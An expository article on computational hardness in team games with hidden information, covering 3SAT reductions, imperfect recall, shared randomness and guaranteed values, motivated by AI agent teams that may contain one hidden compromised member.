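# Computational hardness in hidden-information games, and cooperation in AI teams with a hidden compromised member

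## What is a game of hidden information, and what would make a team stable?

A team of software agents can divide a job so that each member sees only what its own part requires. One agent might read customers' bug reports, another write the fixes, and a third test them. Suppose an intruder may have taken control of one of the three, and the others cannot tell which. The compromised member keeps sending plausible messages while it tries to make the job fail. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe several real systems like this. An attacker may control some machines in a computer network that has to keep running anyway. In federated learning, a central server merges machine-learning models trained by many separate devices, a few of which may send doctored input.

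Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, ask two questions about such a team. They ask how high a payoff the loyal members can guarantee themselves whatever the compromised member does, and whether the plan that secures this payoff can be computed quickly enough to be useful. The first question has an answer in any finite game, but computing the plan is often much harder. Explaining why requires a few terms from game theory and the theory of computation.

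### Who moves, and who sees what

Two loyal agents, A and B, play a game as a team. Nature, the game theorist's name for any source of chance, flips a fair coin, and only A sees how it lands. B then calls heads or tails, and the team scores 1 if the call matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. B can only guess, so the team's expected score is 1/2. In a second version of the game, A sends B one word, "heads" or "tails", before the call. If A reports the coin truthfully and B repeats the report, the team scores 1 every time.

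A game tree lists every possible course of a game, move by move. The coin game with a message has a tree of 15 positions: the start, two positions after the flip, four after A's message, and eight endings. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal definition in which exactly one player acts at each position before the end, nature acts with fixed probabilities, and each ending has a payoff for every player. In the coin game, A and B always receive the same payoff, so it is a common-payoff game.

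Hidden information is represented by information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. All positions in a set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to distinguish them. Without a message, B has one information set, which contains both results of the flip. With a message, B has two, one for each word it might hear, but each still contains both results because the rules allow A to send either word after either result. B learns something from the word "heads" only if it knows how A chooses its words, and every team in this subject faces a larger version of that difficulty.

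A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has seen or done. Formally, all positions in any one of the player's information sets must follow the same sequence of that player's own earlier information sets and actions. Perfect recall is a weaker condition than perfect information. A poker player can remember every card and bet she has seen and still not know her opponent's hand. A and B each act once, so both have perfect recall. But if the pair were treated as a single player, that player would see the coin, forget it, and then have to call it. This resemblance between a team and a forgetful player matters for which team games are easy to solve.

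A pure strategy fixes one action for each of a player's information sets. A has two information sets (coin shows heads, coin shows tails) with two words available at each, so A has four pure strategies. B has four as well. A joint plan is one strategy for each member, fixed before play, and the game therefore has sixteen joint plans without randomness, with these expected scores:

| | B repeats the word | B calls the opposite | B always calls heads | B always calls tails |
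|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reports the coin | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A reports the opposite | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A always sends "heads" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A always sends "tails" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two of the sixteen plans are perfect. In one of them, A misreports the coin every time, which works because B expects it.

Players can also randomize. Under a mixed strategy, a player draws one complete pure strategy at random before play and then follows it. Under a behavioral strategy, the player makes a separate, independent random choice at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can achieve the same results with either kind of strategy. The difference matters for a team, because drawing a whole joint plan at random requires the members to share the draw.

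An example from Carminati and colleagues amounts to the coin game with an eavesdropper. An opponent, C, hears A's word and also calls the coin. The team wins 1 if B is right and C is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise. If A and B each randomize privately, C can learn anything from the word that B can, and the team's best expected payoff is −1/2, which means winning one round in four. Now suppose A and B secretly toss a second coin before the game. If it lands heads, A will report truthfully and B will repeat the word. If it lands tails, A will report the opposite and B will reverse it. B is now always right. To C, the word is equally likely to be true or false, so C is wrong half the time and the team's expected payoff rises to 0. A shared secret can therefore help a team considerably, but a team that doesn't know which of its members are loyal will have trouble establishing one.

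### Two things "stable" can mean

Stable cooperation in a team can mean either of two properties, and the coin game is enough to distinguish them.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing its own. In one plan, A always sends "heads" and B always calls heads. A cannot improve the score alone because B ignores the word, and B cannot because the word carries no information. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it scores 1/2 in a game where the team could score 1. Of the sixteen plans in the table, six are Nash equilibria, and four of those six score 1/2. To get from one of these four to a perfect plan, A and B would have to change together. Carminati and colleagues reject Nash equilibrium as a standard for teams because it is only locally optimal in a game of pure coordination.

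In a common-payoff game, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* (Chu and Halpern, 2001) gives a short argument for this. If one member could gain by changing its strategy, everyone would gain, and the new joint plan would beat the best one, which is impossible. Randomizing can't beat the best plan either, because a randomized plan's score is an average of the scores of plans without randomness and cannot exceed the highest of them. (This changes with the eavesdropper, because the team can then benefit from being unpredictable.) Although the best plan is an equilibrium, other equilibria may score much lower.

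The other property is a guarantee. The guaranteed value of a game is the highest expected payoff the team can secure against an opponent that knows its plan. In symbols it is

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the team's joint plan, *y* is the adversary's strategy, and *u* is the team's expected payoff. The order matters. The team commits itself first, and the adversary then picks the most damaging reply. This is a pessimistic assumption, though a fair one for a compromised member, which received the same instructions as everybody else. The guarantee is also an average over nature's moves, so a team with a high guaranteed value can still do badly on a particular day.

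Suppose that A in the coin game is compromised with probability *p*, and B has no way of finding out. A compromised A wants B to miscall the coin. If a loyal A reports the coin truthfully and B repeats the report, the team scores 1 when A is loyal and 0 when A is compromised, because a compromised A will lie. This plan guarantees an average score of 1 − *p*. If B ignores the report and always calls heads, the team averages 1/2 whether or not A is loyal. No other plan, including a randomized one, guarantees more than the better of these two, so the guaranteed value is 1 − *p* when *p* is below 1/2 and 1/2 otherwise.

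When the probability *p* that A is compromised is 1/10, trusting A's message guarantees 9/10. But the plan in which A always sends "heads" and B ignores the message is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither the loyal A, the compromised A, nor B can gain by changing course alone. A team could therefore stay with that plan indefinitely and get little more than half of what it could have guaranteed. A plan can also be optimal when everyone is loyal but do badly when A may be compromised. Trusting the message yields 1 when everyone is loyal, the most any plan can achieve, but it guarantees only 4/10 when *p* is 6/10, which is less than B would get by guessing.

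The two properties are related. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller, cited by Carminati and colleagues, showed that against a single opponent, the joint plans with the highest guarantee are also the team's part of the Nash equilibria that are best for the team. A loyal team can therefore seek the best guarantee without giving up the other kind of stability, but it has to search among the equilibria for the right one.

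### What "hard to compute" means

The coin game is small enough to do that search by eye, but the search grows quickly in larger games. In an example adapted from Chu and Halpern, nature picks one of 10,000 situations, A and B each see their own signal, one of 100 possible, and each then chooses between two actions. The game tree has only 40,000 endings, which fit in a small file. But each player has 2 to the power 100 pure strategies, so there are around 10 to the power 60 joint plans.

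A problem can be easy even when it has many candidate solutions. A lone player with 100 signals and two actions also has 2 to the power 100 strategies, but can quickly find the best one by choosing the best action for each signal separately. Complexity theorists measure difficulty by how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of the input, which for these games is the size of the game tree. They count an algorithm as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some fast algorithm solves. Even an algorithm that is fast in this sense is little use when the game tree is too large to write down, as it is for many real tasks.

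To fit an optimization problem into this scheme, we turn it into a yes-or-no question: is there a joint plan with an expected payoff of at least *r*? In the example with 10,000 situations, a proposed plan is easy to check, because we can look up its payoff in each situation and take the average. NP is the class of problems for which a yes answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare this to a Sudoku, which can take painstaking work to solve but only seconds to check. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP.

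Two more complexity classes matter once there is an adversary. A team with a plan may need to know whether it holds up against every possible reply. One damaging reply proves that it doesn't, but there may be no comparably short proof that it does. The class coNP consists of problems like this, whose "no" answers have easily checked evidence, and a coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. When the adversary's side has several members who see different things, finding their most damaging reply can itself be a hard search.

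The team's full problem combines both questions by asking whether there exists a plan such that, for every reply, the payoff is at least *r*. Producing a plan isn't enough to prove that the answer is yes, because someone still has to show that no reply brings the payoff below *r*. Questions of this "there exists, such that for every" form belong to Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is a sequence of classes that starts from P and adds one more alternating "there exists" or "for every" at each level. Σ₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP, and most researchers think it is strictly larger than either. Team problems have been proved hard for each of these three classes, depending on who can talk to whom and how well the adversaries coordinate.

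Every such theorem is conditional. If P equalled NP, the whole ladder would collapse, and even problems at the second level would have fast algorithms. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026, some 55 years after the question arose. A related question had just been settled. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP on the same day in November. This is the analogue of P versus NP for computations built only from addition and multiplication, and theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as an easier problem to tackle first. Specialists disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP will follow. Aaronson, in a remark that Basu and Sabin quote, felt that one was "not far". Lance Fortnow, writing a week later in Computational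 Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expected not to see one in his lifetime, from a human or a machine.

NP-hardness describes the worst case in a family of games. If P and NP differ, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every game in an NP-hard family, but a single game in it may still be easy. The coin game, for example, belongs to a hard family and is trivial to solve. Researchers still usually judge difficulty by the worst case, partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* point out, an average means little without fairly specific assumptions about which inputs are likely. But Fortnow, in the same post on Computational Complexity, allows that P could differ from NP while existing solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Chu and Halpern, whose hardness result was motivated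 by a scheme that let airline pilots choose their own routes, similarly thought that recent successes with other NP-complete problems gave some reason to hope that this sort of coordination might be manageable in practice.

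## Why is the best joint plan hard to find even when every member is loyal?

Finding the best joint plan is NP-hard even for a team with no traitor. Chu and Halpern proved this using games that are about as small as team games get, with two players who make one move each, no opponent and no messages.

Nature first picks a world *w* from a finite list, with probabilities that both players know. Player *i* then receives an observation, obs(*w*, *i*), which may be the same in several worlds, and chooses an action. Neither player sees what the other observed or did. A strategy is therefore a function from observations to actions, and the joint plan (*S*₁, *S*₂) has an expected payoff of

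sum over all worlds *w* of Pr(*w*) × pay(*w*, *S*₁(obs(*w*, 1)), *S*₂(obs(*w*, 2))).

The earlier example with 10,000 situations and 100 signals per player is a game of this kind. In its tree, nature moves first, then A, then B, and the tree is about as large as the written-out payoff table.

Chu and Halpern proved that deciding whether some joint plan earns at least *r* is NP-complete in the size of the tree. They use *r* = 1, but the choice of number doesn't affect the result. The problem is in NP because anyone given a plan can quickly compute the sum above. To prove that it is NP-hard, they show that a fast algorithm for these games would also give a fast solution to a famous problem in logic.

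### Turning a formula into a game

The logic problem is 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. A truth assignment makes every variable true or false, and it satisfies a clause if at least one of the clause's literals is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. 3SAT is NP-complete, so we can show that the best joint plan is hard to find by giving a quick way to turn any formula into a game whose best payoff reveals whether the formula can be satisfied.

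Nature draws a clause from a formula with *n* clauses and one of the three literals in it, with all 3*n* combinations equally likely. A sees only the literal's variable, not the clause or whether the variable is negated, and answers "true" or "false". B sees only the clause and picks one of its three literals. The team earns 3 if B picks the literal that nature drew and A's answer makes that literal true, and 0 otherwise.

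A must give the same answer every time it sees the same variable, so a strategy for A is a truth assignment. A strategy for B is a choice of one literal from each clause. Nature's draw matches B's literal in exactly one of the clause's three worlds. That world has probability 1/(3*n*) and a payoff of 3 if the literal is true, so the clause adds 1/*n* to the expected payoff if B names a true literal and 0 otherwise. Because the players plan together, B can name a true literal in every clause that A's assignment satisfies. The best joint plan's expected payoff therefore equals the largest fraction of clauses that any one assignment satisfies, which is 1 only if the formula is satisfiable.

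Chu and Halpern's example has two clauses, (z₁ or not z₂ or z₃) and (z₂ or z₄ or not z₁). This gives six worlds, each with probability 1/6. Suppose A always answers "true" and B always picks the first literal of the clause it sees.

| Nature draws | A sees | A answers | B picks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ from the first clause | z₁ | true | z₁ | 3 |
| not z₂ from the first clause | z₂ | true | z₁ | 0 |
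| z₃ from the first clause | z₃ | true | z₁ | 0 |
| z₂ from the second clause | z₂ | true | z₂ | 3 |
| z₄ from the second clause | z₄ | true | z₂ | 0 |
| not z₁ from the second clause | z₁ | true | z₂ | 0 |

The average is (3 + 3)/6 = 1, which is the most any plan can earn here.

The team can also get stuck in this game. Suppose B picks z₁ in the first clause and "not z₁" in the second, while A answers "true" for z₁ and "false" for z₂ and z₄. The team now averages 1/2. If A changes its answer for z₁, the team gains the second clause but loses the first. B can't raise the average either, because A's answers make every literal in the second clause false. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though it averages only half of what the team could achieve. Control theorists call such a plan person-by-person optimal, and Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized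 Decision Making and Detection Problems*, trace the difficulty of team problems to plans like it. They write that finding one may be fairly easy, but there is no simple test of whether it is also the best plan for the team.

A game's value falls short of 1 if, for example, its formula consists of all eight clauses that contain each of three variables once, plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false. If all three variables are true, for instance, the false clause is the one with three negations. The best plan therefore earns 7/8. The game has only 24 worlds, but A has 8 strategies and B has 6,561, which makes 52,488 joint plans. The symmetry of this formula lets us see immediately that none of them does better than 7/8, but an arbitrary formula offers no such shortcut.

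If both players could see nature's whole draw, choosing the best actions for each draw would be trivial. B would pick the right literal, A would make it true, and they would earn 3 every time in either game. The problem is hard only because the information is split between players who have to act separately.

### What the result needs

Without nature's move, the problem becomes easy however many players there are. They scan the endings of the tree for the highest payoff and agree to follow the path that leads there. With nature's move they can't aim at a single ending, because each choice has to serve every world in which the player sees the same thing. (An opponent can make a game hard even without chance moves, as Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992.)

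The result also needs two players, since a lone player can decide what to do after each observation separately. Extra members don't make the worst case any easier, because they may have nothing useful to do. Adding a powerless opponent doesn't make it easier either, so team games with an adversary are at least as hard. *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (2021) uses Chu and Halpern's theorem to explain why, in general, there is no compact description of everything a team can do unless P equals NP.

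The difficulty also depends on the size of the game's description. Game theorists often write a game in normal form, as a table with one entry for every joint plan. In a common-payoff game, the best plan is the one with the largest entry. But if each player in the earlier example can receive *n* signals instead of 100, with one world for every pair of signals, the tree has 4*n*² endings and the table has 4 to the power *n* entries. Finding the largest entry is fast relative to the size of the table, but the team would first have to build the table, which grows exponentially with *n*.

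When players' interests differ, some questions are hard even with a complete table of payoffs. Chu and Halpern cite a 1989 result by Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel that it is NP-complete to decide from the table whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which every player gets at least *r*. With common payoffs the question is easy, because the largest entry is always a Nash equilibrium and we only need to check whether it is at least *r*.

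A game's description can also be much shorter than its tree, because a few rules can allow a very large number of ways for the game to unfold. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* studies such games, in which agents with different information control a system over many steps. When problem size is measured by the length of the short description, planning for even two agents is hard for nondeterministic exponential time, a class far above NP. No algorithm can therefore be fast in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP.

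### How few choices, and how little uncertainty

Control theorists had met the same obstacle well before 2001. In the 1982 paper *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered two distant agents who each make an observation and must reach compatible decisions without communicating. They asked whether some plan always succeeds. If each agent has two options, a computer can answer this quickly, because each forbidden pair of decisions becomes a clause with two literals, and formulas made of such clauses can be solved in time proportional to their length. The problem is NP-complete if one agent has three options.

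That case is easy only because the plan must never fail. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that finding the plan with the best expected payoff is NP-hard even when both agents have only two actions and every outcome is either a success or a failure. The difference again comes from logic, where checking whether all the two-literal clauses in a formula can hold together is easy, but satisfying as many of them as possible is NP-hard. Tsitsiklis and Athans's theorem already contains the core of Chu and Halpern's, which appeared sixteen years later and doesn't cite it, but Chu and Halpern's reduction is much simpler.

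Tsitsiklis and Athans study two sensors that each take a reading and send a single bit to a central processor, which declares that a signal is present if both bits are 1. The designer has to decide which readings each sensor should report as 1. If the readings are independent given whether a signal is present, the best rule for each sensor is a threshold. A sensor with *N* possible readings then has only *N* + 1 rules worth considering, and the designer can try every pair. Without this independence, minimizing the chance of error is NP-complete, even when a single processor with both readings would never make an error.

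Similarly, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) proved in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that a discrete version of a well-known team problem posed by Hans Witsenhausen is NP-complete. This explained why earlier attempts to solve it by computer had failed.

Finding the best joint plan remains NP-complete even when each player considers at most three worlds possible after its observation. In Chu and Halpern's reduction, B always considers three, one for each literal in the clause. A may consider many more, because one variable can occur in many clauses. Chu and Halpern can reduce A's number to three as well by first rewriting the formula so that no variable occurs in more than three clauses. One way to do this is to replace a frequent variable with several copies and add clauses that force the copies to agree. If both players consider only one world possible, they have perfect information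 and can find the best plan in linear time.

Chu and Halpern explicitly leave open only one complexity question, the case in between, where each player considers at most two worlds possible. *A note on the complexity of determining optimal strategies in games* (Woeginger, 2003) answers a complexity question left open by their paper. For two players, the two-world case is easy, by an argument that Tsitsiklis and Athans had used on a closely related problem. Each observation that either player can make can be drawn as a dot, and each world as a line between the two observations that occur in it. Each dot then has at most two lines, so the drawing consists of separate chains and loops. Along a chain, a computer can work from one end to the other and record, for each action at the current dot, the best total payoff so far. For a loop, it fixes the action at one dot, solves the rest as a chain,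 and repeats this for each action available at that dot. Tsitsiklis and Athans used the method to determine whether a plan always succeeds, but it also works for adding up expected payoffs.

Tsitsiklis and Athans also showed that the problem is already NP-complete when one player has three actions and can narrow its partner's observation down to three possibilities, while the partner has two actions and can narrow the first player's observation down to two. The problem can therefore be hard even when each player knows nearly everything about what its partner sees. This is because A's best action depends on B's plan for two or three observations, which depends on A's plan for some others, and so on across the whole game. The pattern of these dependencies matters more than the amount of uncertainty. For example, the problem becomes easy again when the observations are two readings of the same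 quantity that never differ by more than a fixed amount, and Tsitsiklis and Athans give a fast way to decide whether some plan always succeeds in that case.

### Settling for nearly the best

A team might settle for 90 percent of the best payoff, but Chu and Halpern say, without writing out a proof, that essentially the same argument makes it NP-complete to come within a fixed fraction of the optimum. The claim is correct, but proving it takes more than the ordinary NP-completeness of 3SAT. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* points out that in the formulas produced by the standard proof of that result, it is easy to satisfy every clause but one. With 1,000 clauses, the best payoff in the corresponding game would be either 1 or 0.999, and a team could get 0.999 without learning which it was.

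The PCP theorem (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), proved in the 1990s, provides the missing gap. In the form used in Håstad's *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001), it gives a constant *c* below 1 and a fast way to turn any problem in NP into a formula of one of two kinds. If the answer to the problem is yes, some assignment satisfies every clause, and if it is no, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction *c* of them. Chu and Halpern's reduction turns these formulas into games worth either 1 or at most *c*, so any algorithm guaranteed to achieve more than a fraction *c* of the optimum could tell the two kinds apart. *AM with Multiple Merlins* (2014) describes the PCP theorem itself as a result about how hard it is to estimate the value of a cooperative game in which two players move simultaneously.

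If each clause of a 3SAT formula contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8, since only one of the eight combinations of values fails. A fast, non-random method can always find an assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction of the optimum is NP-hard. In the games built from such formulas, a team can therefore quickly find a plan worth at least 7/8, but unless P equals NP, it has no fast way to guarantee any larger fixed fraction of the best plan's value. In the game with eight clauses, the best plan is worth exactly 7/8.

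Other two-player games are much worse. Håstad uses a close relative of Chu and Halpern's game. One player sees a clause and gives values for all three of its variables, while the other sees just one of those variables and gives a value for it. They win if the first player's values satisfy the clause and the two agree on the shared variable, so they can win every time if the formula is satisfiable. If it isn't, the second player's answers form a truth assignment that must fail some clauses. To satisfy a failed clause, the first player has to contradict that assignment on at least one of the three variables, and nature picks such a variable at least a third of the time. So when every assignment fails at least a fraction 1 − *c* of the clauses, the team loses with probability at least (1 − *c*)/3.

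That gap is small, but nature can widen it by drawing *u* separate rounds at once. Each player sees all of its own *u* questions before answering any, and the team has to win every round. A team that could win one round for certain can still win them all. Ran Raz proved in 1998 that otherwise the chance of winning every round falls exponentially as *u* grows, even though the players may coordinate their answers across rounds. For any fixed *u*, the game tree still grows only as a fixed power of the formula's length. So for any fixed fraction of the best payoff, whether a half or a hundredth, there is a family of two-player games in which guaranteeing that much is NP-hard.

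Raz's theorem covers two players. For larger teams, the same exponential fall is still a conjecture, which *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (2026) addresses for the special class of XOR games. The hardness of approximation holds whether or not the conjecture is true, since a larger team can include the two players of a hard game.

### Ways around the hardness

Tsitsiklis and Athans drew a practical lesson from their results. If it is hard to work out whether agents can manage without talking to each other, it may be better to let them talk even when they don't strictly need to. The extra messages might not improve a single decision, but they could save much of the computation that goes into designing the plan. (This advice assumes that everyone tells the truth.)

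Chu and Halpern hoped the problem might be manageable in practice, and their own theorem gives some support for this. It shows that the team's problem is in NP, so one can translate it into a logical formula and give it to a program that solves such formulas. How well this works depends on the game. An air-traffic scheme had prompted their paper, and they left it to further research to determine whether pilots' route choices could reasonably be written as a game that a computer can solve.

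## Why does a team resemble one player who forgets, and which team games are easy?

Nine years before Chu and Halpern's theorem, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo studied how much one player can guarantee itself in a two-player game where whatever one gains the other loses (a zero-sum game). In *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1992), they gave an algorithm that finds the best strategy quickly, relative to the size of the game tree, when the players have perfect recall. They also proved that if the player forgets, even deciding whether it can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, and that the problem is harder still when both players forget. These results apply to teams because a team whose members see different things is mathematically equivalent to one player who forgets.

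### How forgetting makes a game hard

A version of Koller and Megiddo's construction starts from a 3SAT formula, as Chu and Halpern's does, but an opponent, rather than nature, picks the clause. B sees the clause and names one of its three variables. A hears the variable's name but doesn't see the clause, and sets the variable to true or false. The pair scores 1 if A's answer makes the clause true and 0 otherwise.

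If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, A can answer from it and B can always name a variable that makes the clause true, so the pair can guarantee 1. If no assignment does, every joint plan fails on at least one clause, and an opponent that knows the plan will pick that clause. Drawing a plan at random can't guarantee 1 either, because each plan still fails on some clause. Since the tree has only six endings for each clause, a fast way to tell whether the pair can guarantee 1 would also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

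A single player could do both jobs by reading the clause, naming a variable, forgetting the clause, and then setting the variable. This player has the same choices as the pair, with the same information at each choice, so its problem is exactly as hard. If it could remember the clause, it would set the variable to satisfy the clause and score 1 every time.

Even a short game can be hard for a forgetful player with no opponent. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) reports NP-hard cases in trees only three moves deep with three actions at each information set, or four moves deep with two.

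Forgetting can also make the best strategy impossible to write down exactly. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, describe a player who chooses left or right three times and can't remember whether it has chosen before. Three lefts cost it 2, three rights cost it 1, and any other combination costs nothing. The player would like to vary its choices, but every decision looks the same to it, so all it can do is choose left with some fixed probability *p* each time. Its expected payoff is

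−2*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³,

which is highest when *p* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. No fraction equals that number. Koller and Megiddo had already found a two-player game with the same property. Theorists therefore usually ask whether a player can reach a given payoff, and allow a tiny error.

### A team as one forgetful player

Carminati and colleagues turn a team into a single player by erasing the members' names from the game tree and changing nothing else. An imaginary coordinator now makes each member's decisions with only the information that member had. The members can have perfect memories, as A and B do in the coin game, but the coordinator forgets when the turn passes from one member to another who hasn't seen the same things.

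A joint plan for the team is a pure strategy for the coordinator, with the same payoff. We can also turn a forgetful player into a team by assigning each of the player's information sets to a different member and dividing the payoff equally among them. Each member then acts at only one information set and has nothing to forget. Hardness results and algorithms for either kind of game therefore apply to the other.

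(The player who chooses left or right three times falls outside this translation, because it meets the same information set more than once. It is more like three identical copies of a program, none of which knows whether it is running first, second or third.)

Designers sometimes have reasons to build agents that forget. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about the individual. They also describe agents spread over several sites, which may have to act at one site before they learn what happened at another.

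### One shared draw or several private ones

A and B defeated the eavesdropper by secretly tossing a coin together before play. A team that shares a secret random draw can pick a whole joint plan at random, which is a mixed strategy for the coordinator. If the members randomize separately, the coordinator is using a behavioral strategy. By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall does equally well with either, but a forgetful coordinator may not.

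Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the difference with a penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets which one, and picks again just before kicking. The shot works only if the two choices agree. This becomes a team game if A makes the first choice and B the second, with a payoff of 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else.

With a shared coin, A and B can both choose left or both choose right, each half the time. The goalkeeper stops half the shots, so the pair guarantees 1/2. If they toss private coins, their choices agree only half the time, and they guarantee 1/4. No other way of randomizing separately guarantees more. But if the goalkeeper had to commit first, A and B could both choose the side the goalkeeper covers less and score at least 1/2 without a coin. So with private coins, there is no equilibrium between the goalkeeper and a coordinator who can revise both choices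 at once. Tewolde and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a game with forgetful players has an equilibrium of this kind is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, allowing for a tiny error.

Carminati and colleagues compare how hard it is to compute the guaranteed value with and without a shared draw. Against a single opponent with perfect recall, both problems are NP-complete. When the opponent is also a team with divided information, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the members randomize separately and Δ₂ᴾ-complete if they share a draw. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve given a program that instantly solves NP problems. It lies inside Σ₂ᴾ, and most theorists think it is smaller. Both results hold even when each team has a small, fixed number of members and the game has no chance moves.

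The hardness proof for teammates who randomize separately uses two teams whose members set the variables of a formula. Each team has its own variables, and each of its three members receives one to set without learning which ones the others received. Teammates who give the same variable different values incur a heavy penalty, which forces each team to stick to a single assignment. The first team can then guarantee a positive payoff only if some assignment of its variables makes the formula true however the other team sets its own. This is a "there exists, such that for every" question, the kind that defines Σ₂ᴾ.

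A shared coin gives the team a better guarantee. It probably also makes the problem easier, because the team can average any two of its randomized plans by tossing another shared coin to decide which to follow. This lets an algorithm find the best mixture by repeated elimination. It proposes a mixture, uses the NP program to find the most damaging reply, rules out a region of mixtures based on that reply, and repeats. Members who randomize separately can't average their plans this way. For example, A and B need no coin to play "both left" or "both right", but they can't play each half the time without sharing one.

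### Pooling what the members know

If every member immediately told the others everything it saw and did, the coordinator would stop forgetting. The team would then be a single player with perfect recall, and it could use Koller and Megiddo's fast algorithm or the more practical one they later developed with Bernhard von Stengel. The later method uses linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers can solve very large problems of this kind.

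Even a player with 100 signals and two actions has far too many pure strategies to give each its own probability. The sequence form, which Romanovskii introduced in 1962 and von Stengel later rediscovered, avoids this by assigning a number *q* to each sequence of the player's own moves. The number is the probability that the player would make all those moves if the other players and nature gave it the chance. The empty sequence has probability 1, and at every information set the probability divides among the available actions:

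*q*(sequence leading to the set) = sum over actions *a* of *q*(that sequence followed by *a*).

The player with 100 signals needs only 200 unknowns and 100 of these equations, not counting the empty sequence. The program's size grows with the number of information sets and actions, while the number of strategies grows exponentially.

Each ending contributes to the expected payoff its own payoff, times nature's probability of allowing it, times one such number for each player. Once the first player's numbers are fixed, finding the opponent's most damaging reply is a linear program. A standard technique called duality turns this minimization into a maximization, so a single linear program can find the first player's best guaranteed payoff.

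The method needs perfect recall because a single equation has to cover every position in an information set. A forgetful coordinator can arrive at the same set by different sequences of its own moves, but it has to choose each action equally often after all of them. Let *x*(*h*) be the coordinator's contribution to the probability of reaching position *h*, and *ha* the position that follows when it takes action *a*. For two positions *h* and *h*′ in the same information set,

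*x*(*ha*) × *x*(*h*′) = *x*(*h*′*a*) × *x*(*h*).

The unknowns now multiply one another, which a linear program can't handle.

Members don't always need to report their own actions. If each member knows everything earlier members knew when they acted, but not which actions they took, a shared random draw lets each member work out those actions from the joint plan. The coordinator in such a team forgets only its own actions, a condition called A-loss recall. Carminati and colleagues show that their method then runs in polynomial time. In the penalty kick, for example, a shared coin lets B know which side A chose without having seen it.

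With private coins, B can't work this out. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) proves that deciding what such a team can guarantee when its members randomize separately is NP-hard, even if its only opponent has perfect recall and nature makes no moves. But *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) lists the problem as easy if the player seeking the guarantee has perfect recall and only its opponent has A-loss recall.

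A linear program often returns a randomized strategy, though a team may prefer a fixed plan. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, point out that fixed plans are easier to interpret and verify, and don't require members to share random bits. But requiring a fixed plan can make the problem hard even with perfect recall. Hansen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Blair and others, which uses the problem of dividing a set of weights into two groups with equal totals.

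A simple game illustrates the idea. Nature draws one of the weights, with probability proportional to its size, and the player puts it in the left or right box. The opponent opens a box without seeing the draw or the player's choice. The player scores 1 if that box is empty and 0 otherwise. The player can guarantee an expected score of 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose the box. A fixed plan can guarantee 1/2 only if it assigns exactly half the total weight to each box, and deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete.

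A hidden compromised member makes pooling information unreliable because its reports may be false. In the coin game, treating A and B as one player would give a value of 1, but B can't guarantee that much when A may be lying about the coin.

Pooling also gives a compromised member everything the others know, including the outcome of their shared draw. If someone on the team told the eavesdropper C how the secret coin had landed, C could decode every word and always call correctly. The team would then lose every round, for a payoff of −1 instead of 0.

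### Games without moves by nature

Chu and Halpern observed that a team with common payoffs and no moves by nature only has to agree on a path to the best ending. The coordinator's forgetting does no harm here, because the members can choose every action on that path in advance.

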